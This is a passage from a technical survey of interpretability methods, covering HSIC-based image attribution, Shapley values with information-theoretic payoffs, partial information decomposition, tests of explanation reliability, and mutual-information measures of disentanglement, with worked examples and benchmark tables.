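The scores have a simple form when the output is either 0 or 1 and its kernel only tests for equality. A patch's score is then a²/4, where a is the change in the probability of output 1 when the patch goes from hidden to visible. The interaction score for patches 1 and 2 is c²/32, where c is the effect of patch 1 when patch 2 is visible, minus its effect when patch 2 is hidden.

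Suppose first that the model recognises the object only if both patches are visible (AND). The output is 1 half the time when patch 1 is visible and always 0 when patch 1 is hidden, so a = ½ and the patch scores 1/16. Showing patch 1 changes the output by 1 if patch 2 is visible and by 0 if patch 2 is hidden, so c = 1 and the interaction is 1/32.

If either patch is enough (OR), the output is always 1 when patch 1 is visible and is 1 half the time when it is hidden, so a is again ½. Showing patch 1 now changes nothing if patch 2 is visible and raises the output by 1 if patch 2 is hidden, so c = −1. Under XOR, where the output is 1 when exactly one patch is visible, a = 0 and c = −2.

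| Rule | Each patch | Interaction | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1 |
| OR | 1/16 | 1/32 | −1 |
| XOR | 0 | 1/8 | −2 |

AND and OR receive identical scores because squaring removes the sign of c. The scores therefore cannot distinguish patches that the model needs together from patches that can replace each other. One can still estimate c, including its sign, from the masked runs by averaging the output separately for each of the four combinations of the two bits.

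An ordinary HSIC map misses the XOR patches, like any method that scores features one at a time. The total Sobol index would be 1 for both patches, since each contributes to all of the variance, but it would not show which patches interact. Novello and colleagues note that HSIC also has a total version, which did not significantly improve results in their tests.

In a photograph of a puma, they found an interaction of 9.2 between the left and right whiskers. The highest score for a single patch, covering the eye and forehead, was 8.2, so they conclude that the interaction matters more. But this comparison depends on the scale of the kernel. Halving k₀ leaves the decomposition valid but halves the single scores and quarters the interactions, giving 4.1 for the eye and forehead and 2.3 for the whiskers.

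Novello and colleagues also describe such pairs as regions that affect the output only when both change together. The interaction score cannot show this, because the AND and OR patches also affect the output individually. The highest scores may also be partly due to chance, since a 7 × 7 grid has 1,176 pairs and the largest of so many noisy estimates will tend to be too high. They chose the photographs as illustrations and say that not every image has significant interactions.

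### Results on ImageNet

Novello and colleagues compared the method with others on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks. The table gives results for ResNet50. Grad-CAM++ is a refinement of Grad-CAM, and VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies when one adds noise to the image.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
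| HSIC, 764 masks | 0.106 | 0.470 | 0.96 |
| HSIC, 1,536 masks | 0.105 | 0.481 | 1.67 |
| RISE | 0.114 | 0.554 | 8.43 |
| Sobol | 0.121 | 0.370 | 5.25 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.185 | 0.480 | 4.10 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.138 | 0.386 | 1.02 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.124 | 0.497 | 0.13 |
| VarGrad | 0.134 | 0.527 | 0.10 |

RISE's lead on insertion (0.084 over HSIC with 764 masks) is about ten times HSIC's lead on deletion (0.008). The deletion scores have error bars of 0.003 and 0.004, so HSIC's lead is modest. Among the methods that use only the model's outputs, HSIC had the best deletion score and RISE the best insertion score on all four networks. Some gradient methods beat HSIC on deletion, including integrated gradients on EfficientNet (0.078 against 0.094).

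Novello and colleagues attribute the split to the shape of the maps. RISE maps are more diffuse than HSIC maps. Deletion starts from the intact photograph and favors a map that picks out a few decisive regions. Insertion starts from a black image and favors a more diffuse map, which adds secondary evidence sooner.

To support this, they increased the grid on MobileNetV2 from 6 × 6 to 10 × 10, which sharpens the map. Deletion improved from 0.097 to 0.090, but insertion worsened from 0.402 to 0.340. Part of the difference between two methods' scores can therefore come from the resolution of their maps rather than from how well the methods identify the regions the network uses.

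They also tested how quickly each method's maps converge as the number of masks increases. For 100 photographs, they computed maps from 13,000 masks and measured how closely the patch rankings from fewer masks agreed with the rankings in those maps. HSIC converged much faster than RISE or Sobol. This is good evidence that HSIC gives stable maps from few runs, though stable maps can still be wrong.

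### Explaining an object detector

An object detector returns a box, a class and a confidence that the box contains an object, so the method has to summarize the output as a single number. Novello and colleagues use the score from D-RISE, an earlier extension of RISE to detectors. This score combines the overlap between the original box and the new one, the similarity of the class probabilities, and the confidence.

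They explained YOLOv4's detections in 1,000 photographs from the COCO collection. Besides deletion and insertion, the table includes μFidelity, which blacks out random sets of pixels and measures the correlation between the drop in the output and the total importance of those pixels.

| Measure | HSIC | D-RISE | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.088 | 0.074 | 0.070 |
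| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.658 | 0.634 | 0.646 |
| μFidelity (higher is better) | 0.568 | 0.442 | 0.476 |
| Seconds per image | 34 | 155 | 192 |

HSIC was the fastest and scored best on insertion and μFidelity, but worst on deletion. This reverses the ImageNet pattern, so the difference between sharp and diffuse maps does not by itself explain both sets of results.

In one photograph, YOLOv4 labelled a zebra as a cat, and the HSIC map highlighted a real cat in the bottom right corner. D-RISE did not produce this explanation, even with more masks and other grids. The explanation is plausible, and one could test it by covering the cat and running the detector again.

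### Black patches, grid size and missing signs

A score of zero means that replacing a patch with black does not change the distribution of the output. If a patch is already black, replacing it does not change the image, so the patch scores zero even if the model responds to its darkness.

The model may also treat black itself as evidence for a class. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, gave networks images consisting only of replacement values, such as a constant colour or noise. For most of these replacements, the model still predicted some class confidently. They also found that, among the usual replacements, those that removed more information produced images less like the training data. They propose generating a replacement for each model by searching for an image that brings the activations entering its last layer close to zero.

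The masked images in HSIC attribution are far from natural because about half of each image is black. A mask keeps 24.5 of the 49 patches on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5, so almost no mask keeps more than 36. The scores measure the model's behaviour on these masked images, and its behaviour on the intact photograph may differ.

Novello and colleagues prefer deletion to insertion because deletion stays closer to the original image. Picard and colleagues, who include Thomas Fel from the HSIC work, partly support this preference. They found that about 80% of the insertion score comes from images unlike the training data, while most of the deletion score comes from images close to it. But the ranking of methods by deletion changed depending on what replaced the deleted pixels, on both ResNet50 and a vision transformer.

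Picard and colleagues prove that this can happen even in a linear model. If the deletion test replaces features with zero, RISE, occlusion and integrated gradients are among the methods that achieve the best possible score. If the test adds uniform noise instead, two methods based on plain gradients score best. The HSIC experiments used black as the replacement in both the masks and the deletion test, which may favour methods that mask with black over those that use gradients. *Learn to Rank* (2026) reduces this dependence by testing maps with three replacements: black, the mean colour and a blurred copy of the image.

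The grid limits the map's resolution. Each patch in a 7 × 7 grid covers about 2% of the image, and interpolation smooths the map without adding detail. A finer grid locates small features better, but hiding a smaller patch usually changes the output less, so separating its effect from noise takes more masks.

HSIC scores also have no sign, so they don't show whether a patch raises or lowers the output. If showing one patch raises the average probability of "cat" from 0.3 to 0.7 and showing another lowers it from 0.7 to 0.3, both can receive the same high score, although the second is evidence against a cat. RISE preserves this difference because a patch that lowers the output gets a low average. Comparing the average output with each patch visible and hidden would add a sign to an HSIC map without running the model again.

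The missing sign should matter most for images the model got wrong, where some regions lower the probability of the true class. Chen and colleagues revealed up to a quarter of each misclassified image, most important regions first, and recorded the highest probability the model gave to the true class. This probability averaged 0.271 with RISE and 0.215 with HSIC for CLIP, and 0.243 and 0.171 for ImageBind. These results fit the explanation but do not prove it, because RISE also did better at insertion on images the models classified correctly.

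### Comparisons on newer models

Chen and colleagues tested HSIC and RISE with 500 masks each on 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs per model. The models include transformers (ViT-L, Swin-L and the larger CLIP) and two based on Mamba, an architecture that processes image patches as a sequence without relying mainly on attention.

| Model | Deletion, HSIC | Deletion, RISE | Insertion, HSIC | Insertion, RISE |
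|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.087 | 0.110 | 0.445 | 0.492 |
| CLIP (ResNet-101) | 0.066 | 0.072 | 0.357 | 0.403 |
| CLIP (ViT-L) | 0.157 | 0.162 | 0.440 | 0.535 |
| ViT-L | 0.190 | 0.195 | 0.525 | 0.618 |
| Swin-L | 0.359 | 0.334 | 0.553 | 0.566 |
| ImageBind | 0.188 | 0.153 | 0.441 | 0.470 |
| LanguageBind | 0.103 | 0.115 | 0.407 | 0.475 |
| Vision Mamba | 0.207 | 0.201 | 0.487 | 0.535 |
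| MambaVision | 0.154 | 0.142 | 0.275 | 0.294 |

RISE won on insertion for all nine models. HSIC won on deletion for five, including both convolutional networks, but lost on the other four. HSIC's advantage on deletion in the original experiments, which used only convolutional networks, therefore does not hold reliably for other architectures.

With equal numbers of masks, HSIC was also no faster than RISE, taking 0.90 seconds per image on ResNet-101 compared with 0.84. HSIC was eight times faster in the original tests probably because it used fewer masks. Its speed advantage therefore depends on RISE needing many more masks, but RISE already had better insertion scores with 500.

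HSIC did better on face recognition, where the images are aligned. On the VGG-Face2 collection, it beat RISE on deletion (0.132 compared with 0.138) and insertion (0.669 compared with 0.653). In one of its failures, a watermark on a photograph of a chameleon drew the HSIC map away from the animal.

Chen and colleagues' method, LIMA, beat both on deletion and insertion for all nine models. It ranks regions by a greedy search, scoring each one by what it adds to the regions already chosen. In the OR example, a second patch would add little once the search had chosen the first, so LIMA can account for redundancy that scoring each patch separately would miss. It needs up to 1,660 runs per image instead of 500.

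Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) also used HSIC to check results that rely on RISE. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, they studied whether people can predict where an internal feature of a vision transformer responds in a new image. They scored each participant's click on the image against a RISE map, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is best. The highest point of the HSIC map scored between 0.889 and 0.949 on the RISE map for the typical feature, so the two methods mostly agree on the main location.

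When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against HSIC maps instead, the results for the six models fell by 0.06 to 0.14. The best model stayed first, but the second, a small supervised transformer, fell to fourth. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.71, which is not statistically significant with six models. Agreement between RISE and HSIC is also weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods, because both rely on random masks and could share errors from them.

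### HSIC in language models

Masking can hide words as well as patches, and the work on Sobol indices included tests on text classification. But HSIC is not a standard choice for text. *Interpreto* (2025), a software library for explaining language models, offers four methods that change the input: occlusion, LIME, Kernel SHAP and Sobol.

In studies of language models, HSIC more often measures dependence between internal quantities. *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025) uses it to trace information through a model's written reasoning and reports peaks at what it calls "thinking tokens". *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) computes HSIC between the final-layer representation of each token and a representation of the correct answer, and treats tokens with unusually high values as crucial to the reasoning. *Hypothesis Testing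 the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) uses HSIC to test for independence when checking claims about circuits, the small parts of a network that are thought to perform a particular task.

Scores for reasoning tokens do not support the same conclusions as scores from masks, which the experimenter sets at random. A token's representation can depend on the correct answer even if the model does not use it to reach that answer, just as body mass index was informative about a prediction that did not use it. Testing whether the token matters would require removing or changing it and checking whether the model's answer changes.

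## Dividing credit among features, and testing the result

When two features are exact copies of a one-bit answer, mutual information gives each feature the full bit, and conditional mutual information gives each zero. A fair division would give each half a bit.

### Shapley values with information as the payoff

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to split a group's payoff among its members. Here the members are features, and the payoff of a set S is v(S) = I(Y;X_S), the information that the features in S together give about Y. A feature's Shapley value is the amount that adding it raises the payoff, averaged over every order in which the features can be added one at a time.

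With two copies, the feature that comes first contributes 1 bit and the other contributes nothing, so each gets 0.5 bits. With XOR, only the feature that comes last contributes, and each again gets 0.5 bits. With AND, each feature gets 0.406 bits.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, apply this division to a trained model over a whole dataset. Their method, Shapley additive global importance (SAGE), uses the payoff

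v(S) = (loss of the model's average prediction) − (loss of its prediction from X_S).

To get a prediction from X_S alone, one fills in the missing features by conditioning on the known ones. If the model is optimal and the loss is cross-entropy, v(S) equals I(Y;X_S), and each SAGE value is an average of the conditional mutual information between the feature and Y, given different sets of other features.

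SAGE values can be negative if the model is not optimal. Suppose a model predicts that Y matches a feature X with probability 0.9, but a fault in data collection has since made X random. The model's average loss is now 1.737 bits, compared with 1 bit for guessing, so X has a SAGE value of −0.737 bits. The mutual information between X and Y is zero, which would not reveal that using X makes the model's predictions worse. Covert and colleagues report that SAGE can help identify corrupted features when a model performs unexpectedly badly.

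Thirty features form more than a billion sets, so SAGE samples random orders of the features instead of evaluating every set. The variance of the estimates is inversely proportional to the number of samples. One can therefore compute confidence intervals for the scores and stop sampling when the largest standard deviation is, for example, below 1% of the range of scores.

Equal division can understate the importance of a feature that has many copies. Suppose Y consists of two independent bits, and the data contain ten copies of one bit and a single copy of the other. Each of the ten copies gets 0.1 bits of credit and the single copy gets 1 bit, although both bits of Y are equally important. Someone who kept only the top few features could lose most of the credit for the duplicated bit.

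### Explaining how certain a prediction is

For a single prediction, Shapley values usually divide the model's output among the features, which can hide a feature that affects only how certain the output is. Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, give an example with two features, X and Z, each uniform between 0 and 1. The outcome Y is normal with mean X and standard deviation Z. The expected outcome depends only on X, so ordinary Shapley values give Z no credit, although Z determines how far Y is likely to fall from its mean.

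One proposal is to use entropy as the payoff. For an input x, the payoff of a set S of features is −H(Y|x_S), so a feature gets credit for reducing uncertainty about Y. The scores add up to H(Y) − H(Y|x), which can be negative for a single input. Suppose it rains on 10% of days overall (0.469 bits of entropy) but on 50% of days when the air pressure is falling (1 bit). On such a day, the pressure reading scores −0.531 bits because it makes the forecast less certain.

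Watson and colleagues also analyse SHAP-KL, an earlier method with the payoff −KL(p(Y|x) ‖ p(Y|x_S)). This payoff rises as the prediction from x_S gets closer to the prediction from the whole input. With this payoff, the same pressure reading scores +0.737 bits because it changed the forecast considerably. Averaged over all days, both payoffs give the mutual information between pressure and rain, but on a single day the entropy payoff measures the gain in certainty, while SHAP-KL measures the change in the forecast.

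A relevant feature can score zero under the entropy payoff. If a feature raises the probability of rain from 0.2 to 0.8, the entropy is 0.722 bits before and after, so the feature scores zero, whereas SHAP-KL gives it 1.2 bits. Watson and colleagues prove that a feature contributes nothing to a given set at any input exactly when Y is conditionally independent of the feature given that set. They also prove that exact cancellations like the one in the rain example are rare, but add that near-cancellations may be common in finite samples.

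One can calculate the entropy of a classifier's prediction from its predicted probabilities. With an ensemble of models, one can also separate noise in the data from the models' lack of knowledge. The average entropy of the individual predictions measures the noise. The rest of the entropy of the averaged prediction comes from disagreement among the models, which reflects their lack of knowledge. If two models give one of two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the averaged prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, of which 0.469 bits are noise and 0.531 are disagreement. If both give 0.5, the whole bit is noise. Dividing the disagreement among the features could help decide which examples to label next, since more data can reduce disagreement but not noise.

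### Separating overlap from joint action

Copies and XOR inputs have the same Shapley values, although copies repeat each other and XOR inputs are informative only together. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, distinguishes them. It divides the information that two features give about Y into redundant information R, which either feature provides, unique information U₁ and U₂, which only one of them provides, and joint or synergistic information J, which requires both:

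I(X₁;Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂;Y) = R + U₂

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + J.

It follows that I(X₁;Y|X₂) = U₁ + J. *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection* (2021) uses this identity to analyse methods for choosing features. The Shapley value of X₁ is the average of I(X₁;Y) and I(X₁;Y|X₂), or U₁ + (R + J)/2. Each feature therefore gets half of the redundant information and half of the joint information, and the Shapley value does not show which of them a feature's credit came from.

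In an example from *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (2020), Y consists of three independent random bits, and N is a separate random bit. Feature A contains the first bit of Y, the second bit, and the XOR of the third bit with N. Feature B contains the second bit of Y and N. The first bit is unique to A, the second is redundant, and recovering the third requires both features. The Shapley values are 2 bits for A and 1 bit for B.

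The three equations have four unknowns, so the decomposition also needs a definition of one of the parts. *Quantifying Redundant Information in Predicting a Target Random Variable* (2014) starts from a measure of the information common to all the features. Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) start from unique information. They consider every joint distribution in which each feature keeps its own relation to Y but the relation between the features may change. U₁ is the smallest value of I(X₁;Y|X₂) among these distributions.

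For AND, one such distribution makes the two inputs always equal. X₁ then adds nothing to X₂, so U₁ is zero. This gives the same split as Williams and Beer's measure, 0.311 bits of redundant and 0.5 bits of joint information, even though the two coins are independent. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) uses the same definition to study language models. The number of parts grows from 4 for two features to 18 for three and 166 for four, so a full decomposition is feasible for a few groups of features but not for the pixels of an image.

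### Explaining the data or explaining the model

Methods with different purposes also treat redundant information differently. According to *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022), methods for explaining data aim to credit a feature with all the redundant information it contains. Methods for selecting features, such as conditional permutation importance, aim to credit it with none, because another feature already provides that information.

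Suppose X₁ and X₂ are both copies of Y, but a trained model reads only X₁. SAGE as defined above gives each copy 0.5 bits, because anyone who knows X₂ can infer X₁ and hence the prediction. If we instead draw the missing features independently of the known ones, X₂ no longer gives any information about the prediction, so X₁ scores 1 bit and X₂ scores zero. In the terms of Chen, Janizek and colleagues, the equal scores are "true to the data" and the unequal scores are "true to the model".

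The case for being true to the model is strongest when someone wants to know what would change its output. If X₁ and X₂ come from two sensors, a fault in the sensor for X₁ ruins the predictions, while a fault in the other has no effect, a difference that equal scores hide. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) makes the same objection to SAGE: Shapley values can credit unused features merely because they correlate with important ones.

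However, a second model that read only X₂ would make identical predictions on all the data. Its scores would be the reverse of the first model's if they were true to the model, but the same if they were true to the data. A scientist who wants to know which measurements are informative about a disease doesn't need to know which copy the model happened to use. Crediting an unused feature can also expose proxies for it. For example, a lender's model may leave out an applicant's sex but use features correlated with it, so its predictions still differ between men and women. Covert and colleagues accept that crediting unused features may be desirable in some cases.

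The two approaches agree when the features are independent. Otherwise, the choice should depend on the purpose, but practical constraints can determine it without the user noticing. Conditional distributions are hard to sample from, so Covert and colleagues' algorithm draws missing features independently. They acknowledge that the scores then reflect each feature's information value less and the model's mechanism more. The resulting SAGE scores should not be read as shares of I(Y;X_S) when features are strongly correlated.

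### Four axioms for a reliable explanation

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, ask whether explanations stay the same when nothing important has changed. They propose four axioms:

- A small change to the input should cause only a small change in the explanation.
- If one feature becomes a copy of another, merging the two should leave the explanation consistent.
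- A small update to the model should change the explanation only slightly.
- A small shift in the distribution of the data should change the average explanation only slightly.

For each kind of change, the reliability score is 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average distance between the old and new explanations. The score is 1 if the explanation never changes and 0.5 if Δ is 1.

They prove that mutual information and HSIC violate the redundancy axiom when used to score each feature separately against the outcome. If X₂ always equals X₁, the pairs (X₁,Y) and (X₂,Y) have the same joint distribution, so both features get the same score. If that score is positive, the duplicate gets full credit instead of zero.

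However, the axiom as Sengupta and colleagues state it requires that deleting the duplicate's score from the explanation give the same result as merging the features and computing a new explanation. It does not require the duplicate to score zero. The table applies both the stated axiom and the zero-score requirement to two copies of a one-bit answer. In the version they use for their proof, their own method, MCIR, scores a feature by its conditional mutual information given all the others, divided by the sum of these values over the features.

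| Method | Scores of the two copies | Score after merging | Remaining score unchanged by merging | Duplicate scores zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 1 and 1 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | No | No |
| MCIR | 0 and 0 | About 1 | No | Yes |

Mutual information therefore satisfies the axiom as stated and fails only the stricter requirement in the proof. MCIR does the reverse. It gives neither copy any credit, so a reader could conclude from the scores that both are useless and discard the answer entirely.

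Sengupta and colleagues prove that mutual information and HSIC violate the axiom, but also report near-perfect reliability for both on brain recordings, motion-sensor data and Norwegian electricity demand. Both results can hold because the proof applies to the scores before merging, while they calculate reliability by comparing the explanations after merging.

The reported stability is weak evidence because it was not measured. According to the paper's notes, the main table's entries for mutual information and HSIC are normalised dependence scores included for reference, and MCIR's perfect result holds by construction. The table's labels are also confusing, because 0.9968 appears as the drift of integrated gradients under noise in the brain recordings, but elsewhere the paper gives about 0.997 as the method's reliability in the same test.

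A separate set of results points the other way. On simulated data with known causes, mutual information and HSIC were less stable than integrated gradients and SHAP, both under noise and across versions of the model. They did better when Sengupta and colleagues duplicated a motion sensor, but so did random scores:

| Method | Reliability under noise | Reliability across model versions | Reliability with a duplicated sensor | R² using the top features |
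|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| SHAP | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Mutual information | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| HSIC | 0.93 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

For the last column, Sengupta and colleagues trained a linear model of electricity demand on the features each method ranked highest and measured R², the share of the variation in demand that the model accounted for. The features that mutual information and HSIC selected were much less useful than those from integrated gradients.

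Sengupta and colleagues call mutual information and HSIC non-explanatory baselines because they measure dependence across the whole dataset. The resulting scores are the same for every input, so they cannot explain why the model made a particular decision. A constant explanation also gets a perfect reliability score while providing no information, which is why they treat reliability as necessary but not sufficient. However, they also describe computing the dependence separately around each input, which would not give constant scores, so their account is not entirely consistent.

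The criticism does not extend to the HSIC attribution method for images, which computes a new map for each image from the model's outputs. The method sets each mask bit by an independent coin toss, so no bit is a copy of another and the redundancy proof does not apply. Sengupta and colleagues did not test this version.

### Removing features, with and without retraining

A reliable explanation may still be wrong, so researchers also test whether the features it ranks highly matter to the model. Picard and colleagues found that the usual tests for images, deletion and insertion, rely partly on images unlike the training data. The model's output may then fall because the image is unfamiliar rather than because it has lost evidence for the class.

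The two tests also treat redundancy differently. Suppose an image has four patches, either of the first two is enough for a class probability of 0.9, and the other two are irrelevant. With neither informative patch, the probability is zero. A map that ranks the informative patches first and second has a deletion score of 0.34 and an insertion score of 0.79. If a map ranks one of them first and the other last, its insertion score is still 0.79, but its deletion score worsens to 0.79. A good insertion score therefore requires ranking only one of the informative patches early, while a good deletion score requires ranking both early. A method that gives redundant patches zero, as MCIR does with copies, could not distinguish them from the irrelevant patches and would risk a poor score on both tests.

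Remove and retrain (ROAR), which Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2018, addresses the problem of unfamiliar images. The method removes the highest-ranked pixels from all the training and test images, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how far its accuracy falls. The new model was trained on images with missing pixels, so their unfamiliarity no longer explains a fall in accuracy.

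But ROAR tests a different model from the one being explained. In the example with two sensors, the original model uses only X₁. After X₁ is removed, the retrained model can learn to use X₂ instead and lose no accuracy, so the correct explanation scores no better than one that highlights an irrelevant feature. The new model can also learn from the shape of the removed region. If a method accurately outlines a handwritten 3, removing those pixels leaves a hole in the shape of a 3, and accuracy may stay high because the explanation was good. ROAR also takes a lot of compute, since it trains a new model for every method and every fraction of pixels removed.

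Retraining tests have given mixed results for information bottlenecks. M2IB did best on chest X-rays, but InputIBA and IBA did slightly worse than Grad-CAM on small photographs. The comparisons of HSIC attribution by Novello and colleagues and by Chen, Liang and colleagues used deletion, insertion and similar scores without retraining, so they do not show how the method's maps would perform under ROAR.

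### Randomising the model

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a different test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checked whether the explanation changed. An explanation that stays the same cannot depend on what the network learned. In a related test, they trained a network on shuffled labels and compared its explanations with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

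Mutual information between the features and the true labels would fail a check that randomises the model's weights, since it does not involve the model. This failure shows the problem with Sengupta and colleagues' baselines more directly than their stability scores do, because a constant explanation gets a perfect stability score. Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because maps of fresh random noise would also change whenever the weights did. Combining the check with a stability test rules out constant explanations and pure noise, but not a stable explanation that depends on the model in the wrong way.

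IBA passed a limited version of the test, in which Schulz and colleagues randomised the final layer. HSIC attribution should respond to randomised weights too, because its scores depend on the masks only through the model's output. The scores may not change much, though, since even an untrained network can respond strongly to edges or bright regions.

### Testing explanations on people

None of these tests measures whether an explanation is useful to a person. One way to find out is to show two groups of participants some of a model's decisions, with explanations for only one group, and then ask both to predict the model's output on new inputs. The new inputs should come without explanations, because an explanation could give away the output. In 2020 Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal ran experiments of this kind on five explanation methods and found that one of them, LIME, helped people predict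 a model's output on tabular data. Their study did not include an information-based method.

The experiments with people in earlier sections measured other things. Participants in the L2X experiment judged only the reviews whose selected words they saw, so their answers do not show that they could predict the network's label for a new review. The radiologists who preferred REAL-X assessed medical relevance, and Solopova and colleagues measured agreement between people and the detector.

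These experiments also do not show whether the explanations would help someone correct a model. To test this, one could train a model to rely on a planted flaw, such as a watermark that appears mostly in one class, and ask participants to find it with and without explanations. One could then remove the features they identified, retrain the model, and compare its accuracy on images without the watermark. The HSIC maps of a cat beside a misclassified zebra and of a watermark beside a chameleon suggest such a study would be worthwhile, but they are single examples and involved no participants.

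## Measuring disentanglement with mutual information

Disentanglement, the second task, needs different tests from attribution. They compare a model's latent variables with the true factors of variation in the data. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, distinguish three properties of a good representation:

- **Modularity:** each latent variable reflects at most one factor.
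- **Compactness:** each factor affects only one latent variable, or as few as possible.
- **Explicitness:** one can recover the values of the factors from the latent variables.

Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, use images of rectangles to show that a representation can have some of these properties without the others. If the length is x and the width is y, the four latent variables x, x², y and y³ are modular but not compact. A single latent variable that depends on both x and y is compact but not modular. Very noisy copies of x and y would be modular and compact but not explicit.

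If a model uses more latent variables than there are factors, it cannot be both perfectly modular and perfectly compact, because at least two latent variables must share a factor. Carbonneau and colleagues prioritize modularity, and Hsu and colleagues do the same in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023).

Checking these properties requires data with known factors, which usually means synthetic images. The factor labels are used only in the test, not in training. Besides dSprites, a common choice is 3D Shapes, which shows one object in a simple room. It has 480,000 images, one for each combination of 10 floor colours, 10 wall colours, 10 object colours, 8 sizes, 4 shapes and 15 viewing angles. Because each combination appears exactly once, the factors are independent, as in dSprites. Two somewhat more realistic datasets are Cars3D, which has rendered cars seen from different angles,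 and SmallNORB, which has photographs of toys under varied lighting.

### The mutual information gap

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, introduced the mutual information gap (MIG). For each factor v_k, one computes its mutual information with every latent variable and takes the difference between the two highest values. Dividing by the factor's entropy puts the gap between 0 and 1, and MIG is the average over all K factors:

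MIG = (1/K) Σ_k [I(z_a;v_k) − I(z_b;v_k)] / H(v_k),

where z_a is the latent variable most informative about v_k and z_b is the runner-up.

For example, a factor with four equally likely values has an entropy of 2 bits. If the best latent variable carries 1.6 bits about it and the next best carries 0.4, the gap is (1.6 − 0.4)/2 = 0.6. The gap would also be 0.6 if the best carried 1.2 bits and the others carried none. MIG therefore does not show whether a factor is spread over several latent variables or poorly encoded in one.

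MIG measures compactness and can miss a complete lack of modularity. Suppose the factors are two independent fair bits, one latent variable has four values that encode both bits, and another is pure noise. Each factor has a gap of 1, so MIG is 1 even though one latent variable mixes both factors. A variant called MIG-sup uses the gap between the two factors that a latent variable is most informative about, which is zero here. However, MIG-sup has to exclude latent variables that carry no information about any factor, and Carbonneau and colleagues point out that there is no objective threshold for excluding them.

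### Scores based on prediction

Chen and colleagues proposed MIG as an alternative to scores that rely on a trained classifier, which they consider ad hoc and sensitive to settings. To compute one such score, the β-VAE score, one picks a factor, draws pairs of images that share its value, and averages the absolute differences between their latent variables. A linear classifier then predicts from these averages which factor the pairs share, and its accuracy is the score. In a disentangled representation, the latent variable for the shared factor barely differs within a pair.

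The β-VAE score is meant to reflect modularity, but Sepliarskaia and colleagues built a mixed representation of three factors in three latent variables that scores 0.9967. The first latent variable copies factor 1 or 2 at random, the second copies 2 or 3, and the third copies 1 or 3. When two samples share a factor's value, the differences between them shrink in two latent variables. Each factor affects a different pair of latent variables, so the classifier can easily tell which factor was shared.

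The FactorVAE score uses batches of images that share one factor's value. It finds the latent variable that varies least within the batch, relative to its variation over the whole dataset, and predicts the shared factor from that variable alone. Sepliarskaia and colleagues showed that this score can fail too. They made each latent variable a weighted sum of three independent normal factors, with weights between 0.4 and 0.6, and the score was still 1. The first latent variable was 0.5v₁ + 0.4v₂ + 0.5v₃. Fixing v₁ leaves this variable with 62% of its variance and the other two latent variables with about 76% of theirs, so the first varies least even though it depends on all three factors.

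DCI, which Eastwood and Williams introduced in 2018, gives separate scores for all three properties under the names disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. It trains a model to predict each factor from the latent variables and records how important each latent variable is to each prediction. The disentanglement score of latent variable i is

D_i = 1 − H(p_i)/log K,

where p_i contains its importances for the K factors, rescaled to add up to 1. A latent variable that matters for only one factor scores 1, and one that matters equally for all of them scores 0. If its importances for two factors are 0.9 and 0.1, it scores 0.53. The overall score weights each latent variable by its total importance.

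This weighting can hide missing factors. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) proves that if a representation encodes some independent factors perfectly and drops the rest, the disentanglement and completeness scores approach 1 as the number of samples grows. Of the three scores, only informativeness falls. The effect at ordinary sample sizes is less clear, because the paper reports a perfect disentanglement score with nine of ten factors lost but elsewhere describes the score as declining when factors are dropped.

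DCI also depends on the predictor. Carbonneau and colleagues found that pure noise scored above 0.3 for both modularity and compactness when the predictor was lasso, a linear regression that pushes small weights to zero. They recommend random forests, which combine many decision trees, and consider that version of DCI the best all-round measure, although it was the slowest.

The separated attribute predictability score (SAP) measures compactness with a gap like MIG's, but for continuous factors it uses R² from linear regression instead of mutual information. It therefore underrates curved relations. When Sepliarskaia and colleagues set each of two latent variables to the 15th power of its own factor, SAP was only 0.32. *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* (2025) proposes a bounded extension of SAP, the Linear Disentanglement Score, which also measures linear dependence and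 so could miss the same kind of relation.

### Other scores based on information

The Modularity score, which Ridgeway and Mozer introduced in 2018, compares a latent variable's mutual information with its best factor to its mutual information with the others:

1 − Σ I(z;v_k)² / [(K − 1) I(z;v_best)²],

where the sum covers every factor except the best. The score depends only on ratios, so noise can score well. If chance gives a useless latent variable 0.002 bits about one of two factors and 0.001 about the other, its modularity is 0.75.

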